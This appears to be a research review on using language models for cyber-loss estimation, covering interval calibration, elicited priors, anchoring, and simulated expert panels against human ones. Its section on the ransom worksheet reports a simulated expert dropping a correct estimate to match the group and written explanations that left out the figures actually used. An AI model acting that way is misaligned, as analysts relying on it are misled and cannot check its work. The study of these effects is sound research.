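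GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much worse at every length. Losses that should have occurred on 1% of days occurred on 5% to 11% of days. Both models also failed nearly all the tests of Expected Shortfall. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, cut GPT-4's rate on the cryptocurrency index from 16% to 5%, which was still far too high.

GPT-3.5 succeeded largely because its forecasts leaned towards losses. With 30 days of data, they missed the actual return by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the two newer models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated the centre of the distribution more accurately but made its tails too thin. Pele and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the newer models overconfident, but did not test this. A firm that checked only how often losses passed the threshold would have preferred GPT-3.5 without noticing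 how inaccurate its forecasts were.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked GPT-4o for percentiles directly. They picked 500 random combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023 and removed anything that identified the company. They gave the model ten years of monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return, with a 10th and a 90th percentile, which together form an 80% interval. The model gave 485 usable replies.

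The intervals contained the actual return 69.3% of the time. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same historical data would have contained it 78.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which finance chiefs' 80% intervals for the stock market contained the outcome only 36% of the time. The model was therefore much less overconfident than those executives, who faced a different question, but it did worse than a simple percentile calculation.

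The actual return was above GPT-4o's high figure in 19.3% of cases and below its low figure in 11.4%, when each should have been 10%. Individual stocks occasionally make very large gains, and the model's ranges left too little room for them. Loss magnitude also has a long upper tail, so a model that made the same error there would underestimate losses from the most expensive ransomware attacks.

GPT-4o widened its ranges as the requested confidence level rose from 60% to 98%, but the widest ranges fell furthest short of the historical data. Chen and colleagues also tried telling it to think step by step, apply a suitable statistical model, avoid human biases, and picture the full distribution before answering. None of these instructions fixed the shortfall at the highest levels.

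### Models as a source of prior distributions

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what seems plausible before seeing the data, and updates it as data arrive. A prior can come from an expert, and several researchers have tried to get one from a language model instead. The model's numbers are then only a starting point, so a poor prior affects the result less when plenty of data follow.

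Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, compared models' priors with those of six psychology researchers, who had estimated the typical size of effects in their own specialties. The models' priors differed more between models than between tasks. GPT-4's were centred on effects about twice as large as most other models' were. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the researchers'. Telling a model to act as an expert in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference.

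They also asked for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, and calculated how many real observations a simple statistical model would need to beat each prior. In many cases it needed two, the smallest number the method allowed. Some of the models' priors were also far too confident. In another experiment, Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, occasionally gave priors for proportions that carried as much weight as a thousand observations or more.

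Suppose a model gives the manufacturer a prior with a mean of 0.2 ransomware events a year, and five years then pass without an attack. The updated estimate falls to 0.1 if the prior carries as much weight as five years of records, but only to 0.199 if it carries as much weight as a thousand years, because the firm's own experience then has almost no effect.

In *AutoElicit* (2025), Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi also found evidence that such priors can help. For simple medical prediction models that add up weighted risk factors, they described each task to a language model in 100 different wordings, asked for a mean and standard deviation for each weight, and combined the replies into one prior. They compared this with an uninformative prior centred on zero, which favours neither positive nor negative weights.

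The most convincing result came from a private dataset, which the language models could not have seen in training. It contained 371 days of home sensor readings from 78 people living with dementia, with each day labelled by whether the person had a urinary tract infection. Capstick and colleagues tried three language models, and priors from all three gave more accurate predictions than the uninformative prior at every sample size. The improved model reached its best accuracy with about 15 labelled days, which would have saved more than six months of labelling. The private data matter because GPT-3.5 could identify six of 11 public datasets from a single row of numbers, as Selby and colleagues found.

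The gains were not universal. On a heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5 mostly returned the uninformative prior itself, so its priors made no difference, though priors from GPT-4-turbo and a DeepSeek model did help. On an artificial task, a language model's prior greatly reduced the error after five examples, but the advantage disappeared after 20.

AutoElicit mainly tested whether priors improve predictions, which a prior can do even when its stated spread is wrong. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) tested whether the spread was accurate in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*. They adapted the AutoElicit approach and asked GPT-4o for a mean and standard deviation for the correlation in each of 2,096 pairs of real variables. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time.

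GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases, regardless of the variables. Gong and Castro Fernandez traced this to the model treating the standard deviation as the sampling error in a study of 100 observations, which is about 0.1 for a weak correlation. The figure therefore left out the model's uncertainty about the correlation itself.

They then built a distribution from the model's token probabilities and used 300 known correlations to choose how much to widen it. Coverage rose to 89.2%, but this required a standard deviation of 0.4 around each candidate value, which makes a 95% interval about 1.6 wide on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. The model still correctly predicted whether a correlation was positive or negative 79% of the time. Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that the amount of widening has to be chosen again if the model, the wording of the request or the quantity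 being estimated changes.

### From test questions to loss estimates

These tests give good reason to distrust the width of a model's loss ranges. Ranges stated at 90% confidence contained the true answer about 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and question type, and ranges stated at 95% contained it only 49% of the time in the correlation test. The results don't give firms a correction they can copy, because the rate varied and ransomware losses might be easier or harder to estimate than any of the subjects tested.

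A firm could test a model much as Cooke's method tests human experts, by asking for 90% intervals on quantities in its unpublished records, such as the cost of rebuilding a server or the hours lost in recent outages. Suppose it asks 20 such questions and rejects the model if six or more intervals miss. A perfectly calibrated model would fail only about 1% of the time, and a model with 63% coverage would fail about 81% of the time. But a model with 79% coverage, the best result in QuantSightBench, would fail only about 23% of the time, so a test this small would usually pass a moderately overconfident model.

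Passing the test shows only that a model can estimate everyday quantities, which have many precedents. The largest losses have few precedents, so the model may have little information for estimating them. Forecasts of loss event frequency are harder to check, because the manufacturer's own record is too short to show whether one was right. An insurer with 100 similar manufacturers could compare their forecasts with the total number of attacks. It would expect about five attacks in a year if each firm's annual frequency were 0.05, and one if it were 0.01. The comparison would show whether the forecasts were too low on average, but not which firms' forecasts were wrong.

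## Experiments on anchoring in models

A model's loss forecasts can also be too low because someone put a low number in the request. To isolate that effect, researchers ask a model the same question in separate sessions with no number, a low number or a high number, changing nothing else. If the answers are consistently higher after the high number than after the low one, the numbers caused the difference. Comparing these answers with those given without a number shows how far each number moved the estimate.

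The method comes from research on people. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants a wheel that landed on either 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The anchoring index divides the gap between the two medians by the gap between the two numbers, which gives 20 / 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the numbers. If a model estimates the manufacturer's typical ransomware loss at $1.6 million when the request mentions $1 million, and at $2.8 million when it mentions $4 million, the index is 1.2 / 3, or 0.4.

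### Hints in a forecasting game

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an early anchoring test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They took 62 questions from a game in which people predict everyday events, such as the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The plain version of each question included a background fact, such as the temperature a week earlier (68°F). Two other versions kept that fact and added a low or a high hint, such as one player's prediction of 60°F or another's of 76°F. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a second number to a question that already contained one. Each model answered each version 30 times.

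On the 54 questions with a relevant background fact, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people on the same questions. The effect was strongest on the 12 questions where the hint was another forecaster's prediction. On two of these, GPT-4's average answers differed by exactly as much as the two predictions did.

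Lou and Sun then tried four instructions on those 12 questions, telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to review their own reasoning. None of the instructions reliably removed the effect. On one question the two predictions were 8 apart, and each model's two answers were still 8 apart after it was told to ignore the prediction.

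Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, the model's original answer lay between the two predictions, and its answer after seeing both was close to the original. For example, GPT-4 answered 3,078 without a prediction and 3,078 again with both, but about 2,695 with only the low one and 3,738 with only the high one. The other four answers stayed far from the original, including one that rose from 234,700 to about 453,500. An analyst who pastes in a low and a high industry figure gets this benefit only if the model's own estimate lies between them, and that estimate may still be wrong.

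### Random numbers and newer models

A model that follows another forecaster's prediction is not necessarily making a mistake, because the prediction may contain real information, whereas a random number contains none. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) adapted the wheel experiment for six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The questions covered other groups of countries, in case the models had seen the original experiment in training. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100% and took the average, rather than collecting written answers.

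Higher anchors usually raised the models' average estimate. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with a shift of 20 points in the human experiment. Llama-2-7B's shifts varied most between questions and sometimes went in the opposite direction. The comparison with people is loose because the human figure comes from one question and the models answered five others.

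*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports the opposite result, with most of the models tested affected at least as much as people, for whom it gives a typical index of 0.4 to 0.6. Larger models were less affected than small ones, and reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, were affected least. Differences in method can produce such disagreements. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 ways to run a single anchoring experiment, by combining nine models with different instructions, questions, anchor sizes, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for handling extreme answers. A researcher who tried several and reported only one could choose the version that supported a preferred conclusion.

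Reasoning models get better results, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that the amount of reasoning did not change how much they anchored. Telling the models to restate every number in the request before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

The clearest test of current models, Jhang's (2026) *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, distinguishes random numbers from evidence. Jhang asked each model 50 factual questions and included a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt described the number as either the output of an unrelated random-number generator or a figure from a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the answers, which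 suits quantities that vary by multiples, as losses do.

Random numbers had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The anchoring index was also low for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at about 0.04, but it was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. The high random number was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen3-8B's answers were about 2.15 times as high after the high number as after the low one.

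Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them. Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20. Because this remedy can make anchoring worse, a firm would have to test it on its own model.

Differences in anchoring between models can greatly change a loss estimate. Suppose a request includes last year's estimates of the manufacturer's frequency and magnitude, each half the median the model would otherwise give. If the model moves as far toward them as Qwen3-8B moved toward random numbers, both medians fall by about 48%, and the expected annual loss falls from $0.58 million to $0.16 million. If it moves as little as gpt-oss-120b did, the expected loss falls only to $0.55 million.

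### Where models resist, and why

The low figures for the newest models probably overstate how well they would resist anchoring on loss estimates. Jhang dropped GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from the formal anchoring tests because a trial run indicated that they had already learned the answers. A model does not need a hint for a fact it has learned, but no model has learned how often ransomware will hit a particular manufacturer.

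Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite an earlier study by two of them that supports this concern. It found that models with high confidence in an answer could resist a misleading number even when the answer was wrong, while models with low confidence were swayed even when their answers were accurate. Resistance therefore depends on how strongly a model already favours an answer, and a model has little reason to favour any particular answer about a rare loss at a single firm.

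Owusu and colleagues also traced the effect inside four open models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and added a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or a high number. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range between the options and the high number raised it by 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

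A language model consists of many components that pass signals to one another along pathways. The researchers ran the control request, kept the original signals on a chosen set of pathways, and replaced all the others with signals from the request that contained the number. If the model still favoured the correct answer as strongly as before, the chosen pathways accounted for the effect. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the best method for choosing pathways scored 0.92 to 0.97, while methods that chose whole components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to travel along connections between many components rather than sit in a single "biased" part that could easily be removed.

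About two thirds of the most important 5% of pathways were the same for low and high anchors. But pathways found in one version of a model did not always work in another. The base Qwen model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the low anchor's effect in that model, while the set from the instruction-tuned version recovered 29%. A developer who suppressed the pathways in one version would have to check again after further training. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and the pathways could differ when a model writes out a dollar figure.

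### Numbers that analysts paste in

An analyst rarely gives a model a random number. The usual candidates carry some information, and the model should respond to them in proportion to it. For the manufacturer, they might be:

| Number in the request | What it reveals about future losses | Reasonable effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of an attack last year | One real event at this firm | A moderate shift |
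| No attacks last year | One quiet year | A small cut in frequency |
| An industry average | Losses at other firms, often of different sizes | A shift after adjusting for size and for a few very large losses |
| Last year's estimate | Nothing beyond the evidence behind it | None, if the request already includes that evidence |
| A range that management prefers | What managers hope for or can afford | None, unless they give reasons |

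When the anchor is real evidence, the right anchoring index is usually above zero. Suppose a model had estimated the manufacturer's typical loss at $2 million, and the manufacturer then had one attack last year, which cost $0.5 million. Losses from single attacks vary around the typical loss with the σ of 0.843 from the manufacturer's range. If the uncertainty about the typical loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the new event should get a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.843²), or 0.26, and the estimate should fall to about $1.4 million. A model that gave $1 million would have put too much weight on the event, and one that stayed at $2 million would have put none on it.

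A year without an attack deserves even less weight. The earlier prior of 0.2 attacks a year, weighted as five years of records, should fall only to about 0.17 after such a year. An industry average needs the most care. It is real evidence about the mean loss, but the mean can be more than ten times the median, so a model is wrong to treat the average as a typical loss.

An analyst can test whether a model is using a number as evidence or anchoring on it by changing how the number is described, as in Jhang's experiment. The analyst asks for an estimate with "last year's attack cost $0.5 million" in the request, then asks again in a new session, describing the $0.5 million as something irrelevant, such as the price of a machine. If the estimate moves equally far both times, the model is anchoring. If it moves only for the real loss, the analyst can compare the size of the shift with a calculation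 like the one above.

Last year's estimate is the hardest number to leave out, because risk reports usually start from the previous version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a similar situation by having eight models grade work after seeing an earlier score. Seven gave lower grades than when they saw no score. The request that contained the score also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the score's effect.

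An anchor can also come from the question itself. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put models in the role of a manager and asked what percentage of a resource to allocate. In a second version, they first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than some figure, such as 87%. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring, and found each bias in at least some of the models. An analyst who asks "Could this cost more than $5 million?" before asking for a range introduces an anchor in the same way.

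### The ransom worksheet

A worksheet can mislead a model even when every number on it is relevant. Lorenz and Fritz found an example when they reran a study of ransomware risk with simulated experts instead of the original human panel. The experts estimated the average ransom if attackers had help from increasingly capable AI systems. Their worksheet gave two starting figures, a 30% payment rate among victims of successful attacks and an average payment of $550,000 among those who paid.

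The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, that includes attacks in which the victim pays nothing, so the starting point is 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. But the risk model had a separate step for the probability of payment, so this step needed the average among victims who pay, $550,000. The human panel used $550,000 throughout. Lorenz and Fritz ran one panel of five simulated experts on GPT-5.1 and another on Claude Opus 4.1, and four of the five experts in each panel started from $165,000.

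Those eight experts then made only small adjustments, so their choice of starting figure largely determined their estimates. For the least capable AI system, their first estimates were between $170,000 and $180,000, while the fifth expert in each panel gave $560,000 or $575,000.

If the risk model then applies the payment rate as planned, it counts the unpaid ransoms twice. Using the starting figures alone, the average ransom cost per successful attack should be $165,000, but 0.30 × $165,000 gives $49,500, which is 70% too low. The same thing happens to the panels' first-round medians for the least capable AI system:

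| Panel | Median estimate | Cost per successful attack after the 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $165,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $54,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $52,500 |
| GPT-5.1, clearer wording | $575,000 | $172,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, clearer wording | $575,000 | $172,500 |

At the manufacturer's average of 0.202 attacks a year, the error would cut the ransom part of its expected annual loss from about $33,000 to $10,000. In a risk model without a separate payment step, the correct input would be $165,000, and entering $550,000 would overstate the cost more than threefold.

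Most of the experts' written explanations did not reveal the mistake. Those from Opus 4.1 gave only reasons such as "modest increases" from better data theft, and none stated the starting figure. At least one from GPT-5.1 did show the arithmetic. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its final answer. An analyst who read only the Opus explanations would have seen plausible reasons for a figure less than a third of the intended one.

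The second round made the error harder to spot because the Opus panel's dissenter dropped the estimate that would have exposed it. The facilitator told the panel that estimates ran from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000, and that one expert was notably higher. The dissenter, who had used the intended figure, then cut the estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 and gave being an outlier as the reason. A Delphi summary should instead help the group learn from its outliers. The dissenter on the GPT-5.1 panel kept the higher figure and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

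Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to say that the amount applied only when the victim paid. All ten simulated experts now started within 6% of $550,000. The fix cost a few dollars in computing, but someone first had to notice the gap between the models and the human panel, and a firm that had replaced its panel would have had nothing to compare the models with.

### Giving way to a stated view

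The Opus dissenter gave way to a group of other simulated experts. Models give way more readily to people described as experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had unanimously chosen one answer, which was wrong half the time.

On reading-comprehension questions, the models chose the wrong answer 10% to 12% of the time without advice, 16.0% of the time when nine language models gave that answer, and 36.5% of the time when nine experts did. The gap was similar on questions that required several steps of reasoning, at 15.5% for language models and 39.0% for experts. Wrong answers from friends had about the same effect as wrong answers from language models.

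Bajaj and Tiganj also gave the models one answer from a human expert and the opposite answer from a language model. The tested models seldom changed their answers, but on the reading questions, 91% of the changes were toward the expert's answer. These experiments used yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how far a dollar estimate would move. Lou and Sun's results on forecasting questions suggest that numerical estimates are affected too, because other players' predictions moved the answers more than plain facts did.

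Newer models still respond strongly to advice. In another of Jhang's experiments, six model setups judged which of two everyday options was better for someone. Calling one option the default and saying it had been chosen at random had little effect on several setups. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted every setup's judgment by more than five percentage points. Some of that shift is reasonable, since such an adviser would have useful information. If an analyst writes "our security chief thinks this is a $1 million risk", the model's estimate is likely to be closer to $1 million, so it isn't independent support for the chief's view.

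A model's own earlier answer also affects its final choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

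But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model should still be about 56% sure:

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56

A model that keeps its answer after receiving opposing advice should hold that answer with less confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that models lowered their confidence by more than the advice justified, while they responded much less strongly to advice that agreed with them. In a risk assessment, the same pattern would make a model defend its first loss estimate when an analyst only asks it to check the figure, and abandon the estimate too easily when the analyst says it looks too high. Asking for a second estimate in a new session, without the first figure or the analyst's opinion, avoids both problems.

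## Comparing simulated panels with human experts

A simulated expert panel follows the Delphi method, with instances of a language model playing both the experts and the facilitator. For cybersecurity questions, Lorenz and Fritz used five personas: an intrusion detection specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.

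Researchers have tested such panels on figures they could look up. They have also compared them with human panels that answered the same questions.

### Filling in nine risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used simulated experts for a calculation that needed more estimates than human experts could supply. The team, led by the research organization SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The product of the first three is the loss event frequency for all victims combined, and the damage is the loss magnitude.

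The team wanted to know how each factor would change as attackers' AI systems became more capable. It defined a system's ability by the hardest problem it could solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The team approached 43 human experts, and nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, then discussed them with the group and made them again. Every estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence.

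That process takes weeks or months, and the nine scenarios together needed thousands of values. For the other eight, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with five personas. The team used a single round because, in early trials, combining the estimates and asking again had barely changed their quality.

The simulated experts also answered for the small-firm scenario, which allowed a direct comparison with the human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a loss, were often lower, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. They suggest that probabilities may vary less because they cannot exceed 1.

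A firm using FAIR needs to estimate loss event frequency and loss magnitude, and errors in these quantities multiply. If a panel estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage each at half the correct value, its estimate of total risk would be an eighth of the correct value. In the small-firm scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

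Malcolm Murray and colleagues also compared how human and simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The human experts' distributions of total risk developed longer tails as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, which is reasonable, since nobody had observed such a system. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear trend. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because the personas were too alike. They sometimes predicted less danger from an AI system that could solve a harder problem, although they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human panel's estimate of total risk rose steadily with problem difficulty, perhaps because the experts saw all the problems side by side.

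In the calculation, the best AI systems of late 2025 would reduce expected losses in two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms. This strange result came partly from the simulated experts' ranges. Some simulated experts had argued that current AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. They had also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowers the mean. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline damage runs from $0.1 million to $20 million and is most likely $1 million, the mean is about $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.6 million to $3 million, the mean falls to $1.4 million.

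One cybersecurity expert checked every change the simulated experts proposed for implausible values, but the two scenarios in which AI reduced risk remained in the published results. A reviewer who reads best guesses one at a time could easily miss this kind of error, because a rise from $1 million to $1.2 million looks sensible and only the range is wrong. The reviewer also sees the model's figure before forming an opinion, which creates the same anchoring problem that Murray's team raises about the experts who checked its baseline figures. The team advises against using its exact results for decisions.

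### Predicting missing benchmark scores

Nobody knows how many criminals would start using a more capable AI system, so researchers cannot check estimates of that number. Lorenz and Fritz therefore set conditions that any reliable estimator would have to meet. It should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it receives relevant evidence and get worse when it loses that evidence.

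They took the known answers from three cybersecurity benchmarks whose publishers list the percentage of tasks that various AI systems solved. They removed one score, gave five personas the remaining scores and a description of each system, and asked for the missing score. They repeated this for every score and averaged the five personas' estimates from a single round. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true scores.

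| Benchmark | Task | Correlation (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in real software | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | Solving puzzles from hacking competitions | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | Writing code that triggers known flaws | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

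Two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Llama-4 Maverick, the only model tested that does not reason at length before it answers, had an average error of 10.8 points on Cybench.

The high correlation on BountyBench is partly due to the easy distinction between patching and detecting flaws. The AI systems patched 25% to 90% of the flaws they were tested on but detected at most 12.5%, so predicting the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation was about 0.71. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came where the missing system had outperformed every system shown to the panel, so the panel had to guess beyond the known range. A firm also has to guess beyond the known range when it estimates its worst possible ransomware loss.

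Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the systems and benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation within each kind of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. An estimator that guesses the average of the remaining scores gets a negative correlation, because removing a strong system lowers that average and removing a weak one raises it.

Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while restoring the benchmark descriptions barely helped. With the names visible, one simulated expert could place Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 60%, GPT-4o at about 30% and OpenAI's o3-mini at 22.5%. Lorenz and Fritz's memory tests indicated that the models were not simply recalling the published scores.

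The manufacturer's question is closer to the version with hidden names, because no model has learned how good the company's backups are or how quickly its factories could restart. An analyst can describe both in the briefing, but the Cybench panels also saw the scores of 19 comparable systems, and an analyst rarely knows the true ransomware losses of 19 comparable manufacturers.

The panels' ranges were much worse than their best estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges and warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. An analyst who entered them into a simulation as 90% intervals would make the same error as in the earlier manufacturer example, where the correct expected loss was about 19 times the calculated one if coverage was 50%.

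### Repeating three studies of human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also gave simulated panels the questions from three earlier studies of human experts. In one of these, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company if it had an AI system that could solve a given Cybench problem. Without AI, the probability was 25%. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five problems and 330 minutes to solve the hardest.

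Seven experts, split into groups of four and three, had 15 minutes to answer each problem. The team later excluded two who had misread the question. For the third and fourth problems, the published table lists estimates from three people in group A and two in group B. Group A thought a capable AI system would help criminal groups a great deal because many have limited technical skill. Group B argued that real malware development is messier than solving isolated puzzles, so AI would add little. On the fourth problem, group A's average estimate was 58% and group B's was 33%.

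Across the five problems, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from group A by only 5.0 points, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from group B. Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from group A, with generally higher estimates, so it could have been up to 29 points from group B.

In other tests, a simulated panel's estimates seem to have matched those of the more cautious experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared SaferAI's simulated experts with two human groups and found a close match with only one. The ransomware study describes SaferAI's earlier simulated experts as consistent with the more conservative human ones. A firm could therefore report that its panel "agrees with experts" whether its estimates of how much AI would help criminals were high or low.

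The second study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated was the ransomware one with nine human experts. Their panels' probabilities again followed the human medians well, but their counts did not. For the most capable AI system, the median estimates after discussion were:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
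| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models' estimates of the number of attempts differed by a factor of about 19. Opus 4.1 put the number of attackers at almost six times the human figure, whereas SaferAI's panel on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, often estimated lower quantities than the same human experts. The two teams also used different instructions and numbers of rounds, so the model may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a firm cannot correct simulated estimates by assuming that they are always too low or too high.

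The panels' written reasons did not explain the gap between their estimates. Both panels listed the same limits on the number of attackers, including the capacity of criminal networks, pressure from law enforcement and a saturated market. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label 1,862 human and simulated explanations for 11 patterns of reasoning. After they accounted for panel and question, these patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. An auditor could read two sound explanations that name the same constraints and find an estimate of 27 attackers with one and 175 with the other.

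In the third study, from 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz report that the models followed the human medians in the near term and diverged later. In proportional terms, though, the models had already diverged by 2050, when both gave a median of about 65 millimetres under strong warming and the human experts gave 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, and the medians of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 2.6. The models could also have learned the study's published results in training, which makes any agreement with the experts weaker evidence of their skill.

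Across the three studies, the simulated panels were closest to the human experts near a known starting figure and furthest from them when they had to extrapolate. In the malware study, for example, everyone started from the 25% given in the briefing, and the panels' average estimates for the easiest problem rose only to between 27% and 34%, so the agreement there comes largely from that starting figure.

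### Why discussion shrinks the spread

In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave first-round estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. After they read the facilitator's summary and revised, the difference was 0.5 points. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before revision and 4.4 points after it. An analyst who saw only one panel's final estimates would see near-unanimity, although changing the model would shift those estimates almost nine times as far as changing the persona.

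Human experts also move toward the group, but they have had different careers and seen different incidents, so an expert who moves may have learned something from the others. Simulated experts share the same training and briefing, and the persona mainly changes which points they emphasize. When they read that the average is lower than their own figure, many move toward it without new evidence, as the Opus 4.1 dissenter did on the ransom question. The simulated experts cited the panel's average or the feedback in about half of all their written reasons, although they could do so only in the second round. The human experts did so in fewer than 1% of theirs.

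Varying the personas had little effect on the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study, replacing the five security specialists with five copies of a single "superforecaster" persona, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. The average estimates moved by 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points on Opus 4.1. A firm would therefore learn less about its uncertainty by adding a sixth persona than by running the same panel on another AI company's model.

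Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round estimates and by disagreement between the base models that run the simulated experts. Even the first-round spread mainly shows where uncertainty is largest, not how large it is. Panels run on different base models should probably also stay separate, because two models that read a joint summary might converge as the personas did.

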